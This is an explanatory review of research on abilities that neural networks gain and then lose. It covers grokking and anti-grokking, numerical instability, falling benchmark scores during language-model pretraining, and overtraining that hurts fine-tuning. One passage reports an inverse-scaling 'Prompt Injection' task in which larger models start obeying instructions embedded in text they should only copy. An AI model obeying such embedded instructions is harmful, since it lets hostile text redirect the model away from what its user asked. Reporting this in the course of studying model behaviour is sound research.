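In grokking, a network memorizes its training data before it generalizes, the reverse of the order in diffusion models, so memorization is the stage that fades. The network can still lose the general rule later, for instance if training continues on less data. Two researchers report that this can also happen on unchanged data if training runs long enough.

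### Learning to add on a circle

Power and colleagues described grokking in 2022 in small networks that learned arithmetic tables. The most common task since then has been modular addition, which Google's PAIR research group compares to the fruit fly in biology. The network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by a fixed number p, so with p = 113, 100 + 50 gives 37.

Addition modulo p = 113 has 12,769 possible sums. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trained on 40 per cent of them and tested on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 50 follows 49. It can get every training sum right by storing the answers, but this does not help with sums outside the training set.

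In one of the 2022 experiments, with 97 numbers, training accuracy was nearly perfect within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on unseen entries barely improved for 100,000 steps and took almost a million to reach the same level.

Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer does modular addition. It uses rotation, like a clock on which 9 + 5 gives 2. The network places each number at an angle on a circle, adds the two angles, and scores each possible answer c by roughly

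score(c) = the sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Here a and b are the two inputs, and the frequency k is how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 wind around the circle. Every cosine equals 1 for the right answer. For p = 113, with frequency 1 alone, a neighbouring answer would score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. With frequencies 6, 16 and 49 together, the right answer scores 3 and a neighbouring answer scores 0.66.

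Nanda and colleagues identified the frequencies the network used, deleted them from its outputs and recomputed the training loss. Early in training the deletion made little difference, because the network relied on memorized answers. The recomputed loss then rose while accuracy on unseen sums was still poor, so the general circuit was already forming. Nanda and colleagues divided training into memorization, circuit formation and cleanup. Accuracy on unseen sums jumps only during cleanup, when weight decay removes the memorized answers.

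A later network shows signs of the same sequence. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, measured how strongly each frequency appears in the lists of numbers that represent the inputs. If all frequencies were equally strong, the three this network used would account for about 5 per cent of the total. They already accounted for 28 per cent at a checkpoint with 13 per cent test accuracy, and for 89 per cent at peak test accuracy.

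Other networks may solve the task differently. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) fine-tuned a transformer with about 12,000 weights on small modular arithmetic tasks. The model's outputs were periodic, but Ootani found no such circle in its representation of the digits.

### Smaller weights and the critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues proposed in 2023 that weight decay removes memorization because the general circuit is more efficient, meaning it produces equally strong outputs with smaller weights. Once the memorizing and general circuits both answer the training examples correctly, the network can lower its loss only by becoming more confident, which requires its weights to grow. Weight decay penalizes this growth, so training gradually shifts to the more efficient circuit.

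The balance depends on the size of the training set. Each extra example adds something to memorize, while the general rule stays the same. The next table uses invented numbers for the sum of squared weights that each circuit needs to reach the same confidence.

| Training examples | Cost of memorizing | Cost of the general rule | Circuit favoured by weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 100 | Memorizing |
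| 2,000 | 100 | 100 | Neither |
| 4,000 | 200 | 100 | General |

The critical dataset size in this example is 2,000. Varma and colleagues predicted that a network that had grokked on a larger set would lose the general rule if training continued on a set below the critical size. Their experiments confirmed this, and they called the loss ungrokking. They also found that networks trained near the critical size could end with only partial accuracy on new examples.

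Ungrokking differs from ordinary catastrophic forgetting because the network could keep the general rule and still answer every example in the smaller training set correctly. Ungrokking follows a change in the training data, so it isn't a transient ability in the strict sense.

Ootani measured a threshold of this kind by repeating each experiment with several random seeds. The task was to compute the last digit of ab + cd, with 10,000 possible inputs. None of ten runs generalized when the training set covered about 8 per cent of the inputs, four did at 20 per cent, and all ten did at 30 per cent. These results support the existence of a threshold but do not test whether efficiency causes it. Ootani scored each run by its best accuracy, so a later decline would not have shown up.

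As Ootani increased weight decay, the share of runs that generalized rose from 20 to 90 per cent and then fell to zero.

In 2023, Merrill and colleagues described the competition in terms of neurons. Their task was sparse parity, in which a network receives a string of zeros and ones and must predict whether a few fixed positions contain an odd number of ones. A dense subnetwork, spread over many neurons, controlled the predictions at first and generalized poorly. A sparse subnetwork took over when a small group of neurons grew quickly while the others slowly shrank.

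Delayed generalization does not seem to require competing circuits or weight decay. Xu, Vardi and Safran proved in *To Grok Grokking* (2026) that a linear regression model, which has no separate circuits, can fit its training data early and generalize much later when trained with weight decay. Prieto and colleagues obtained grokking without weight decay by changing the loss function, even though the weights grew throughout. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which generalization can also be delayed without weight decay, although weight decay affects whether the model reaches a given test score. Efficiency therefore explains how weight decay can favour the general rule, but it does not explain every delay.

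### Anti-grokking

Prakash and Martin (2025), in *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, reported that a network can lose the general rule without any change to its training data. They call this anti-grokking. (*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) uses the same word for a way of splitting the data that prevents grokking.)

In one experiment, researchers trained a three-layer network, without attention, to recognize handwritten digits from only 1,000 images. They multiplied its starting weights by 8, used no weight decay, and trained it for 10 million steps, or 2 million passes through the images. Training accuracy was perfect within 100,000 steps and stayed perfect. Accuracy on new images peaked at about a million steps and then fell to about 50 per cent.

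The 2026 paper added an experiment with a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition with p = 113. The next table gives the average test accuracy in each phase. Its first row comes from a second experiment on digits, with the starting weights multiplied by 4.

| Task | Before generalizing | While generalizing | After the decline | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 49% | 89% | 62% | 10% |
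| Modular addition | 40% | 97% | 68% | 0.9% |

Both networks remained far above chance, although Prakash and Martin describe the decline as a return to chance. With a small amount of weight decay, the digit network's accuracy fell slightly from its peak and then levelled off. Prakash and Martin do not state the weight decay used for modular addition, which matters because Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking on that task without weight decay.

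They say that they can detect the decline from the weights alone. For a layer with a weight matrix W of N rows and M columns, they shuffle the weights at random and compute the eigenvalues of WᵀW/N, which measure how strongly the matrix amplifies different directions. If the weights were independent random numbers with variance σ², the largest eigenvalue would be close to

σ² × (1 + √(M/N))²

This limit is 4σ² for a square matrix, and they call an eigenvalue clearly above it a correlation trap. They found no traps before the decline. At the end of the digit experiment, the first layer had an average of 7.5 traps and the second an average of 1, and the modular addition network had about 5 per weight matrix.

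Shuffling destroys the arrangement of the weights and leaves only their values, so a trap is mainly a sign that a few weights have become extremely large or that their average is far from zero. Prakash and Martin prove that a single weight can be enough to produce a trap, though in the digit network's first layer it would have to be about 42 times σ. Such weights are a sign that training has been unusual, but they do not show that the network has memorized anything. The researchers also found digit-shaped patterns in the first layer, which are better evidence of memorization.

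Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, tested the traps by replacing them with random values. In most cases, test accuracy fell further or barely changed. The traps accompany the decline, but this result gives little reason to think that removing them would reverse it. The paper also reports traps in two of OpenAI's open-weight language models, but Prakash and Martin do not treat their presence as proof of harm.

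Their other measure is an exponent, α, that describes how quickly the number of large eigenvalues falls off in the unshuffled matrix. In their theory, the ideal value is 2. During the decline, the average α fell from 2.9 to 1.1 in the digit network but rose from 2.0 to 3.9 in the modular addition network. α would be hard to use as a warning without knowing whether to expect a rise or a fall.

Part of the general circuit survived in the modular addition network. Its three frequencies still stood out after the decline, although their share of the input representation had dropped from 89 to 12 per cent. The attention layer continued to use them.

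The evidence for anti-grokking comes from the same two researchers, who extended their work in May 2026 to a GPT-2-style transformer that had to combine two known facts into a new one. No independent replication appears to have been published. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) discusses the effect, but its experiments end by step 50,000. Replication matters because small changes can alter individual runs. Ootani found that changing only the number of processor threads switched 49 of 300 seeds between grokking and not grokking, although the overall rate of grokking hardly changed.

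### Rounding errors and unstable updates

Numerical errors can also stop a network from generalizing. Prieto and colleagues examined the standard 32-bit number format, in which adding anything smaller than about 0.00000012 to 1 leaves 1. Softmax sums the exponentials of all the scores, and once the correct answer leads every other score by about 16 or more, rounding can erase the smaller terms. The loss on that example then becomes exactly zero, and training on it no longer raises the correct answer's score.

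Scaling up all the scores lowers the loss without changing any prediction, so networks drift into a state that Prieto and colleagues call softmax collapse. In runs without weight decay, generalization sometimes began and then stopped when the collapse set in. Generalization lasted longer with 64-bit numbers. Replacing the exponential in softmax with a slower-growing function let networks grok without weight decay.

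Softmax collapse explains why an ability stops improving, but not why it later declines. A related instability might explain the decline. The Adam optimizer divides each update by a running measure of recent gradient sizes. According to *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (2026), that measure shrinks while rounding sets gradients to zero, so the next nonzero gradient causes a very large update and a spike in the training loss. A corrected loss function eliminated the spikes. *Grokking or Glitching?* (2026) also attributes them to low numerical precision.

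Updates of this size could damage a general circuit and leave behind extreme weights, so they may explain the modular addition result. Repeating that run with the corrected loss would test this explanation. The digit experiment used squared error and 64-bit numbers, so softmax collapse could not have occurred. But its optimizer, a variant of Adam, also enlarges very small gradients, and the experiment had no weight decay to limit weight growth. Repeating it with plain gradient descent would show whether the optimizer is responsible.

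### Test error that rises and falls again

Test performance can also recover from a decline. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) reviews double descent, in which test error falls as a model gets larger, rises to a peak where the model is barely large enough to fit its training data, and then falls again. Nakkiran and colleagues reported in 2019 that test error can follow the same course over training time, which they called epoch-wise double descent. The effect is clearest when some training labels are deliberately wrong. The network first learns the main pattern, gets worse as it fits the wrong labels, and improves again with further training. If training stopped while test error was rising, the decline in performance would look permanent.

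### Weight decay in grokking and in the image-label task

Weight decay removes memorization in grokking, while a similar penalty preserved in-context learning in the 2023 image-label experiments. In both cases the penalty favours the solution that needs smaller weights, which appears to be the one that generalizes. The cases differ in which solution forms first. In grokking, a network can memorize a few thousand sums long before it finds the rotation method, so weight decay has to remove an existing memorized solution. In the image-label task, the network learns to use the context early and memorizes the labels slowly, so the penalty can keep memorization from replacing in-context learning.

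The two tasks also differ in training loss. Modular addition follows an exact rule, so memorizing the sums gives no lasting advantage in accuracy or confidence. In the image-label task, memorizing the labels eventually gave a lower loss, and the penalty had to outweigh this advantage. The free energy formula does not cover grokking, because grokking moves the network to a simpler solution.

Weight decay does not protect general solutions as such, since in Nguyen and Reddy's one-layer model it is what makes in-context learning fade.

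## Language model test scores that fall during pretraining

Each network in the grokking experiments learned one task, so any decline showed up in its only test. During pretraining, a language model learns grammar, facts, arithmetic and much else at once by predicting ordinary text. Its average loss keeps falling and most of its test scores rise, but some scores fall.

### Eight tasks on which Pythia got worse

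Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Emergent Inabilities?*, searched systematically for tasks on which a model's scores fall during pretraining and, by their account, were the first to find any. They used Pythia, a set of eight models with 70 million to 12 billion weights that trained on 300 billion tokens of text. They took 12 tasks already known to show inverse scaling, meaning that larger models do worse on them than smaller ones, and asked whether scores also fall as a single model trains. They tested each model at eight checkpoints, the first after 4 billion tokens, with the amount of training roughly doubling each time.

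The 12-billion-weight model's accuracy fell on eight of the tasks. The last column of the table shows the trend over training across all eight models.

| Task | What the model must do | Models that declined | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA-MC2 | Give the true answers more total probability than the false ones | Clear trend | −23.9 |
| TruthfulQA-MC1 | Rate the one true answer above every false one | Clear trend | −11.5 |
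| Memo Trap | End a famous quotation with a different, specified word | Clear trend | −11.3 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | Break a repeating pattern when told to | Clear trend | −9.6 |
| Hindsight Neglect | Judge a bet by its odds and ignore how it turned out | Clear trend | −4.7 |
| Repetitive Algebra | Solve an equation after examples with misleading answers | Largest only | −2.1 |
| Redefine | Use a new meaning that the prompt gives to a symbol | Two largest | −0.8 |
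| Resisting Correction | Repeat a sentence without fixing its mistakes | Largest only | +5.6 |

A t-statistic is the slope of a trend divided by the uncertainty in that slope, and values beyond about ±2 are hard to attribute to chance. It measures how consistent a decline is, not how large. Michaelov and Bergen plot the accuracies but don't give the size of the declines in percentage points. Their calculation treats the 64 results as independent, but each group of eight comes from one training run, so it overstates the certainty.

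On the five tasks with a clear trend, larger models declined more as they trained. On Resisting Correction, the trend across all models was upward, but the largest model, which had been among the best at the task, got worse relatively suddenly. An average over the models would have hidden this decline.

The proportion of eight out of 12 can't be used to estimate how common such declines are, because Michaelov and Bergen chose tasks on which they had reason to expect problems.

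### Scores that reverse more than once

Ten of the 12 tasks came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. The organizers' paper, *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023), also followed models through training. Anthropic supplied models in eight sizes, from 1.6 million to 52 billion weights, with 15 checkpoints each. The first checkpoint was at 0.03 billion tokens, and the token count doubled at each checkpoint up to 275 billion, with a last one at 400 billion.

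Scores on Hindsight Neglect, Pattern Match Suppression and NeQA, a set of questions with "not" added, fell during training at every model size. Scores on Sig Figs, a rounding task, and Into the Unknown, which involves identifying what new information would help answer a question, fell only in large models. In Pattern Match Suppression, a model must continue a sequence such as A, B, A, B, A in an unexpected way. Accuracy on this task dropped sharply at around a billion training tokens in all but the smallest model. The drop probably marks the point at which the models learned to continue patterns, since a model that has not learned this may break a pattern by accident. McKenzie and colleagues mention induction heads when discussing the task but did not look for them in these models.

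Such a fall does not fit the definition of a transient ability, because the early score did not reflect an ability. Large models came closer to the definition on Memo Trap, Redefine, Repetitive Algebra and Prompt Injection, where their performance rose and then fell during training. In Prompt Injection, the model must copy or capitalize sentences and ignore any instructions inside them. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that small models cannot do the copying, somewhat larger ones can, and still larger ones start to obey the instructions.

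In the largest model, accuracy on Resisting Correction fell, jumped at around a billion tokens and fell again near the end of training. Accuracy on Modus Tollens, a logic task, flipped repeatedly at every model size. The correct answer to every Modus Tollens question is "Yes", so a slight shift in a model's preference for "Yes" or "No" can move its accuracy between 0 and 100 per cent.

Other reversals may have gone undetected, because only two of the 15 checkpoints come from the second half of the run. Michaelov and Bergen also had only two from the second half of theirs.

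### Why better text prediction can lower a score

One Memo Trap question is an instruction to write a quotation ending in the word "heavy", followed by the opening words "Absence makes the heart grow". The test compares the model's probabilities for "heavy" and "fonder" as the next word. The numbers in the next table are invented.

| Checkpoint | Probability of "heavy" | Probability of "fonder" | Result |
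|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.03 | 0.02 | Correct |
| Late | 0.15 | 0.60 | Wrong |

In ordinary text, "Absence makes the heart grow" is almost always followed by "fonder". Raising that word's probability from 0.02 to 0.60 cuts the loss on it from 3.9 to 0.5. Requests for a different ending are so rare that mistakes on them barely affect the average loss. The late checkpoint gives the requested ending, "heavy", five times as much probability as the early one, so it has not become less sensitive to the instruction. It gets the question wrong because its memory of the quotation has strengthened faster than its response to the instruction.

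In *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022) studied OPT, a family of Meta models with 125 million to 175 billion weights. On multiple-choice questions, larger models gave more probability to both the correct and the incorrect options. Accuracy improved when the gap between the two probabilities widened.

In Memo Trap, the prompt conflicts with what the model learned in training, much like in the swapped-label test in the image experiments. TruthfulQA has no such conflict because the prompt contains no answer. One question asks what to take for a viral infection. The true answer is rest and fluids, and a false one is a full course of antibiotics. People often write popular misconceptions, so a model that predicts their text more accurately also gives those misconceptions more probability.

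A falling TruthfulQA score therefore does not show that a model has become less able to tell true statements from false ones. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) tested this ability in OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, by training probes to recognize true statements from the model's activations. With a million labeled examples, probes of the 7-billion-weight model had an error rate of 28.6 per cent after 10,000 pretraining steps, 15.1 per cent at the end of the first training stage and 11.1 per cent in the finished base model. The comparison is indirect because Michaelov and Bergen used a different test and a different model. But the results show that information about truth can become easier to read from a model during pretraining, regardless of how the model tends to answer questions.

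### U-shaped scaling across model sizes

Scores that fall as models grow can rise again in even larger ones. Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022, *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*) tested the 11 prize-winning tasks on PaLM, a Google model with up to 540 billion weights. Accuracy followed a U shape on six tasks, kept falling on four and rose throughout on one. The table gives some of the accuracies in per cent.

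| Task | 1 billion weights | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |
| Memo Trap | 54.6 | 33.5 | 31.0 | 40.2 |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |
| Memo Trap, after one example with written reasoning | 4.5 | 77.1 | 90.4 | 82.5 |

Wei and colleagues suggest that each task contains an easier distractor task, such as reciting a famous quotation. In their account, small models can do neither task, so they guess. Medium-sized models do the distractor task and score below chance, and the largest models learn to ignore it. Wei and colleagues call this explanation speculative and did not test it. The recovery in a U-shaped curve can also be partial, since the largest PaLM model still does worse on Memo Trap than the smallest.

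Each column in the table is a separate, finished model, so the U shape does not show that a model whose score has fallen would recover with more training. The 540-billion-weight model may or may not have scored low on Hindsight Neglect early in its run. The smallest model trained on 40 billion tokens and the others on 780 billion, so the change from the first score to the second in each row mixes the effects of size and data.

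Even so, size and training time are partly interchangeable. Xia and colleagues found that OPT models of different sizes had similar average accuracy once they reached the same perplexity (e raised to the power of the average loss). If that held for inverse scaling tasks, a model's score could fall and then recover with more training, provided its loss could fall far enough. Xia and colleagues also found recoveries within single runs. On tokens that the 1.3-billion-weight model predicted steadily worse after the first tenth of its training, larger models got worse for a while and then improved. These recoveries were on individual tokens, though, and the largest Anthropic model's late fall on Resisting Correction shows that a recovery may not last.

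The last row of the table shows that PaLM with 62 billion weights could follow the instructions in the Memo Trap questions but often didn't by default. It got 31 per cent of the questions right from the plain prompt and 90 per cent after an example with written reasoning.

### Open models from 2025 and 2026

Recent models' scores on standard benchmarks mostly improve throughout pretraining. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 improved consistently on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Its scores on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, and OpenBookQA, a test of science knowledge, rose quickly early on. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a model trained on 4.19 trillion tokens. Its developers tested 54 checkpoints with the same prompts and settings and averaged the scores in groups of five. Every benchmark score was higher at the end than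 at the start. The last 1.7 trillion tokens added 2.6 points on MMLU and 7.1 on HumanEval, a coding test.

These benchmarks rarely include questions where a common answer competes with the correct one, and the earlier declines occurred on such questions. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) used tests of this kind on checkpoints of OLMo-3 and the Swiss model Apertus. One test flipped the labels in the prompt for eight sentiment and topic classification datasets, so the model could answer correctly only by learning the new labels from the examples. In another, every example in the prompt had the same answer, but the test question had a different one. The models switched back and forth between using the examples as intended and relying on memorized or superficial patterns, and between true answers and answers that merely sound true. Apertus's performance on common datasets was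 stable.

Late checkpoints can therefore be worse on such tests. The 32-billion-weight OLMo-3 generalized better after 4.5 trillion tokens than after 4.9 trillion across the tests the researchers used to compare the two. The researchers selected this pair of checkpoints, so the comparison does not show that late checkpoints are generally worse.

There is less reason to expect a decline in individual languages. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, tested the 1-billion-weight version of BLOOM, a multilingual model, on subject-verb agreement. Accuracy jumped at about 6 billion tokens, by different amounts in languages such as English and Arabic, and levelled off after 55 billion. They report no later fall, but they looked at only one grammatical skill.

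### Whether in-context learning fades in real language models

Whether in-context learning appears to fade during pretraining depends on how strictly a test separates use of the context from knowledge stored in the weights. Anand and colleagues used a strict test, a syllogism task built from tokens that Pythia-1.4B had not encountered in training. The model's accuracy rose and then fell, ending below chance, while its accuracy on the same task with common tokens kept improving until it was nearly perfect. The checkpoints were 5,000 steps apart, far closer together than those of Michaelov and Bergen. This is the clearest case of in-context learning that fades in a model trained on ordinary text, but natural prompts rarely consist of tokens that were absent from training.

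Xia and colleagues saw no overall decline on ordinary tasks. They gave OPT checkpoints two worked examples before each question, and average accuracy over 74 tasks improved as perplexity fell, at every model size. This is weak evidence against fading, because a model can answer many such questions from its weights and would get the same score if it stopped using the examples. The average also hides considerable fluctuations in accuracy on individual tasks.

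The flipped-label test on OLMo-3 and Apertus falls between these two. It uses natural text and familiar words, and it makes the model choose between following the examples and relying on what is stored in its weights. The models' use of the examples came and went, whereas in the small image networks it disappeared permanently. In real language models, in-context learning on familiar material has so far been unstable, and nobody has shown that memorization permanently replaces it.

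### Other explanations for a falling score

**Prompt format.** A model can fail a test because it cannot handle the question's format. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the 1-billion-weight OLMo 2 scored near chance on multiple-choice tests after its first training stage, but that the same instruction training used on larger models made it highly competitive. Learning the format can also lower a model's score. One NeQA question reads "A beagle is not a type of", with the options "dog" and "pigeon". A model that cannot handle the format guesses and gets half the questions right, while one that has learned the format but ignores the "not" picks "dog" and scores worse.

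If a fall came only from the format, adding examples to the prompt should remove it. McKenzie and colleagues found that examples improved the trend across model sizes on Pattern Match Suppression, Prompt Injection, Repetitive Algebra and Modus Tollens. On Memo Trap and Hindsight Neglect, examples raised the scores of Anthropic's models, but larger models still did worse than smaller ones, so format explains at most part of the fall.

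NeQA has 300 questions, Hindsight Neglect 315 and Memo Trap 936, which is few enough for noise to affect the scores. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports swings of 2 to 3 points between checkpoints even on MMLU, which has thousands of questions. On another test, telling two models apart required averaging five checkpoints. Noise is unlikely to account for the five clear trends in Pythia. But all the models answer the same questions, so repeating a test on more models does not correct for a quirk in its wording.

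All eight Pythia models read the same text in the same order, so an unusual stretch of text could lower a score in all of them at the same point. This is unlikely to explain the falling scores on Hindsight Neglect and Pattern Match Suppression, which also fell in Anthropic's separately trained models. It could help explain the hopping in OLMo-3 and Apertus, if the text a model read most recently affects which pattern it follows.

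A high learning rate can make scores unstable because it keeps the weights moving, and lowering it towards the end of training usually settles them. The effect is hard to isolate because developers often change the data at the same time. For example, OLMo-2 finished with a short stage that combined a new mix of text with a falling learning rate, and its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 25 to 58 per cent within 5 billion tokens. Neither Michaelov and Bergen nor McKenzie and colleagues could separate these influences, since both tested models that others had already trained. Separating them would require repeated training runs with the text reshuffled and, separately, with a different learning-rate schedule.

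### Features that fade while the score holds

Parts of a model can also fade without its score falling. Bayazit and colleagues studied this in Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and BLOOM-1B using crosscoders, small networks that break a model's internal activations into features. Each feature ideally responds to one recognizable thing, such as plural nouns. A crosscoder learns a single list of features shared by several checkpoints, so researchers can see whether a feature in one checkpoint also exists in another.

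They then estimated how much each feature contributed to choosing the right verb form, as in "the dogs run" rather than "the dogs runs". The estimate approximates how much switching off the feature would change the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong verbs. For each feature, they calculated each checkpoint's share of the feature's total effect across checkpoints. The Pythia-1B checkpoints came after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens of training.

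| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Features tied to particular words or word pieces mattered most early in training, and more abstract grammatical ones took over later. Accuracy on subject-verb agreement rose from about 50 per cent to above 90 per cent between 128 million and 4 billion tokens and then stayed level. Much of the replacement happened during this plateau, so it would not have shown up in test scores. In OLMo-1B, abstract features were still appearing up to 3 trillion tokens.

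In BLOOM, many early features worked in only one language, and features shared across languages gradually replaced them. The overlap in features between English, French, Spanish and Portuguese dipped slightly at 55 billion tokens but was much higher at 341 billion. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features with the other languages, and most of those Hindi shared concerned punctuation.

Here a better mechanism replaces an older one that did the same job, much as bigram inference replaces unigram inference in the Markov chain networks. But on Memo Trap, the model's choice of answer changes. A fading feature therefore does not indicate that a test score will fall.

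The evidence for this replacement has limits. Bayazit and colleagues examined only the middle layer of each model. They named the features by reading the text that activated them most strongly, which involves judgment. Their method of estimating effects does not guarantee that a feature caused the model's choice. The shares in the table show when a feature mattered most, not how much it mattered compared with other features.

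## Overlong pretraining and answers lost during fine-tuning

A falling benchmark score makes a loss of ability during pretraining easy to notice, but two other kinds of loss can occur while scores rise. A model can improve on every test throughout pretraining and still become a worse starting point for fine-tuning, the further training on a smaller dataset that turns it into an assistant. During fine-tuning, a model's average score can rise while it stops solving particular problems that it solved earlier in the run.

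### Longer pretraining and worse assistants

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) named the first of these losses catastrophic overtraining in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*. They took checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B and fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations with an assistant. They chose the best learning rate for each checkpoint and averaged three runs.

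Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints improved steadily up to the last one, at 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, that last checkpoint did worse than the one at 2.3 trillion, scoring up to 3 per cent lower on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2 per cent lower on ARC, a set of science questions. On these tests, it performed at the level of the checkpoint at 1.5 trillion tokens, which had half as much pretraining.

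The result depended on the fine-tuning data and on the test. When the researchers taught the same checkpoints to answer questions about images, scores on that task kept improving with longer pretraining, but scores on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell. OLMo-7B showed no decline after up to 3 trillion tokens. For the smaller model this is about 3,000 tokens per weight, and for the larger one about 430, so the larger model may simply not have reached the point of decline. (A common rule for using computing power efficiently recommends about 20.)

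### Testing sensitivity with random noise

Springer and colleagues propose that a model becomes more sensitive as it trains, so the same size of change to its weights does more damage. To test this without the complications of fine-tuning, they trained small models with 15 to 90 million weights on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text. They added random noise to the weights and measured how much worse the models predicted web text.

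For a given amount of noise, the damage grew steadily with the length of pretraining. At first the models improved faster than the damage grew, so longer pretraining still gave better predictions after noise was added. Later the damage grew faster than the models improved, and longer pretraining gave worse predictions. With more noise, this reversal came earlier.

The researchers derived the same pattern for a simple linear network that learns the features of its data one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength s lowers the loss by s². But the noise then disturbs that feature too, which raises the loss by 2dγ²s, where d is the size of the network's layers and γ² is the variance of the noise. If d is 10 and γ² is 0.05, this increase equals s. Learning a feature of strength 3 then lowers the loss by 9 and raises it by 3, while learning one of strength 0.5 lowers it by 0.25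 and raises it by 0.5. Once only weak features are left, further pretraining lowers the loss without noise but raises the loss with noise.

Unlike random noise, fine-tuning moves the weights towards a new task, so the researchers also fine-tuned the small models on mathematics, code, question answering and text classification. At a fixed learning rate, longer pretraining again led to more damage. Even with the best learning rate for each model, longer pretraining eventually worsened prediction of web text for four of six datasets, and performance on the new task for two.

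### The role of the learning rate

The OLMo checkpoints all came from one training run in which the learning rate gradually fell, so the later checkpoints had both seen more tokens and trained at a lower learning rate. In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) argue that the falling learning rate is the main cause.

Their explanation relies on sharpness, the curvature of the loss around the current weights. In many networks, sharpness rises during training to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1 the limit is 20, and at 0.01 it is 200. Lowering the learning rate therefore lets the network move into sharper regions. This exact limit may not apply to language models, which train with more complicated optimizers.

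Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give a formula that connects sharpness to forgetting:

rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × (distance the weights move)² × curvature in that direction

If the curvature is five times as high, fine-tuning that moves the weights the same distance does five times the damage. This holds only for small changes to the weights.

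Rofin and colleagues used two models to examine the learning rate and the token count separately. The developers of SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, and Apertus, with 8 billion, kept the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and lowered it only at the end. Rofin and colleagues estimated sharpness by adding noise to the weights and measuring how much the predictions changed, much as Springer and colleagues had done. Sharpness stayed flat while the learning rate was constant, even as the token count grew, and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. When they fine-tuned SmolLM3 checkpoints at a high learning rate, forgetting jumped at the same point in pretraining. They call this evidence correlational because they did not train the models themselves.

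The small models of Springer and colleagues complicate this account. Their sensitivity grew with the number of pretraining tokens even though every model finished pretraining with a learning rate of zero. However, a longer run with that kind of schedule also spends more steps at low learning rates, so this experiment does not fully separate the two causes either.

Watts and colleagues, who include three of the researchers behind the 2025 study, trained models with 60 million weights on a fixed 192 billion tokens and varied the learning-rate schedule. Lowering the learning rate over the last 20 per cent of the run gave the best base model, but lowering it over only the last 5 per cent gave the least forgetting after fine-tuning. A higher peak learning rate also reduced forgetting, even where it made the base model worse. The schedule therefore affects forgetting even when the number of tokens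 is fixed, though these runs don't rule out a separate effect of tokens.

They also reduced sharpness directly with an optimizer called SAM, which computes each update from nearby weights where the loss is higher. After fine-tuning on code, the pretraining loss of a model trained with SAM rose by 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a standard model that had learned the code equally well. SAM models also forgot less than standard models with the same pretraining loss, so the benefit did not come merely from slower pretraining. Using SAM for 50 billion tokens at the end of OLMo-2-1B's pretraining cut forgetting by 31 per cent after fine-tuning on mathematics.

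Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with a billion weights each, using different learning rates. At the same loss on the fine-tuning data, models trained with higher rates did worse on six tests of general ability, and their internal activations had moved further from those of the base model.

### Partial replications and exceptions

In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) avoided comparing checkpoints from one run by training separate billion-weight models on 20 to 320 billion tokens and completing the learning-rate decay in each. They then gave every model further pretraining on mathematical text, fine-tuning on mathematics problems and reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. The table shows the finished models' accuracy, in per cent, when the most common of 16 answers is taken as the model's answer.

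| Pretraining tokens | Mathematics | Other reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| 80 billion | 21.4 | 31.0 |
| 160 billion | 22.5 | 31.6 |
| 320 billion | 25.0 | 29.9 |

Only the tests outside mathematics declined, and only by 1.7 points. The decline began after about 160 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the amount at which OLMo-1B peaked. Both results show that more pretraining can hurt a fine-tuned model, but the harm began at different token counts.

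Other studies also support this growing sensitivity. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) reports that longer pretraining can make fine-tuning outcomes less stable under small disturbances in MultiBERT and OLMo, although it made small vision models more stable. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports less decline in OLMo-1B when the training objective shifts gradually from pretraining to instruction data, or when some pretraining text stays in the training data throughout. The abrupt change of data therefore causes part of the damage.

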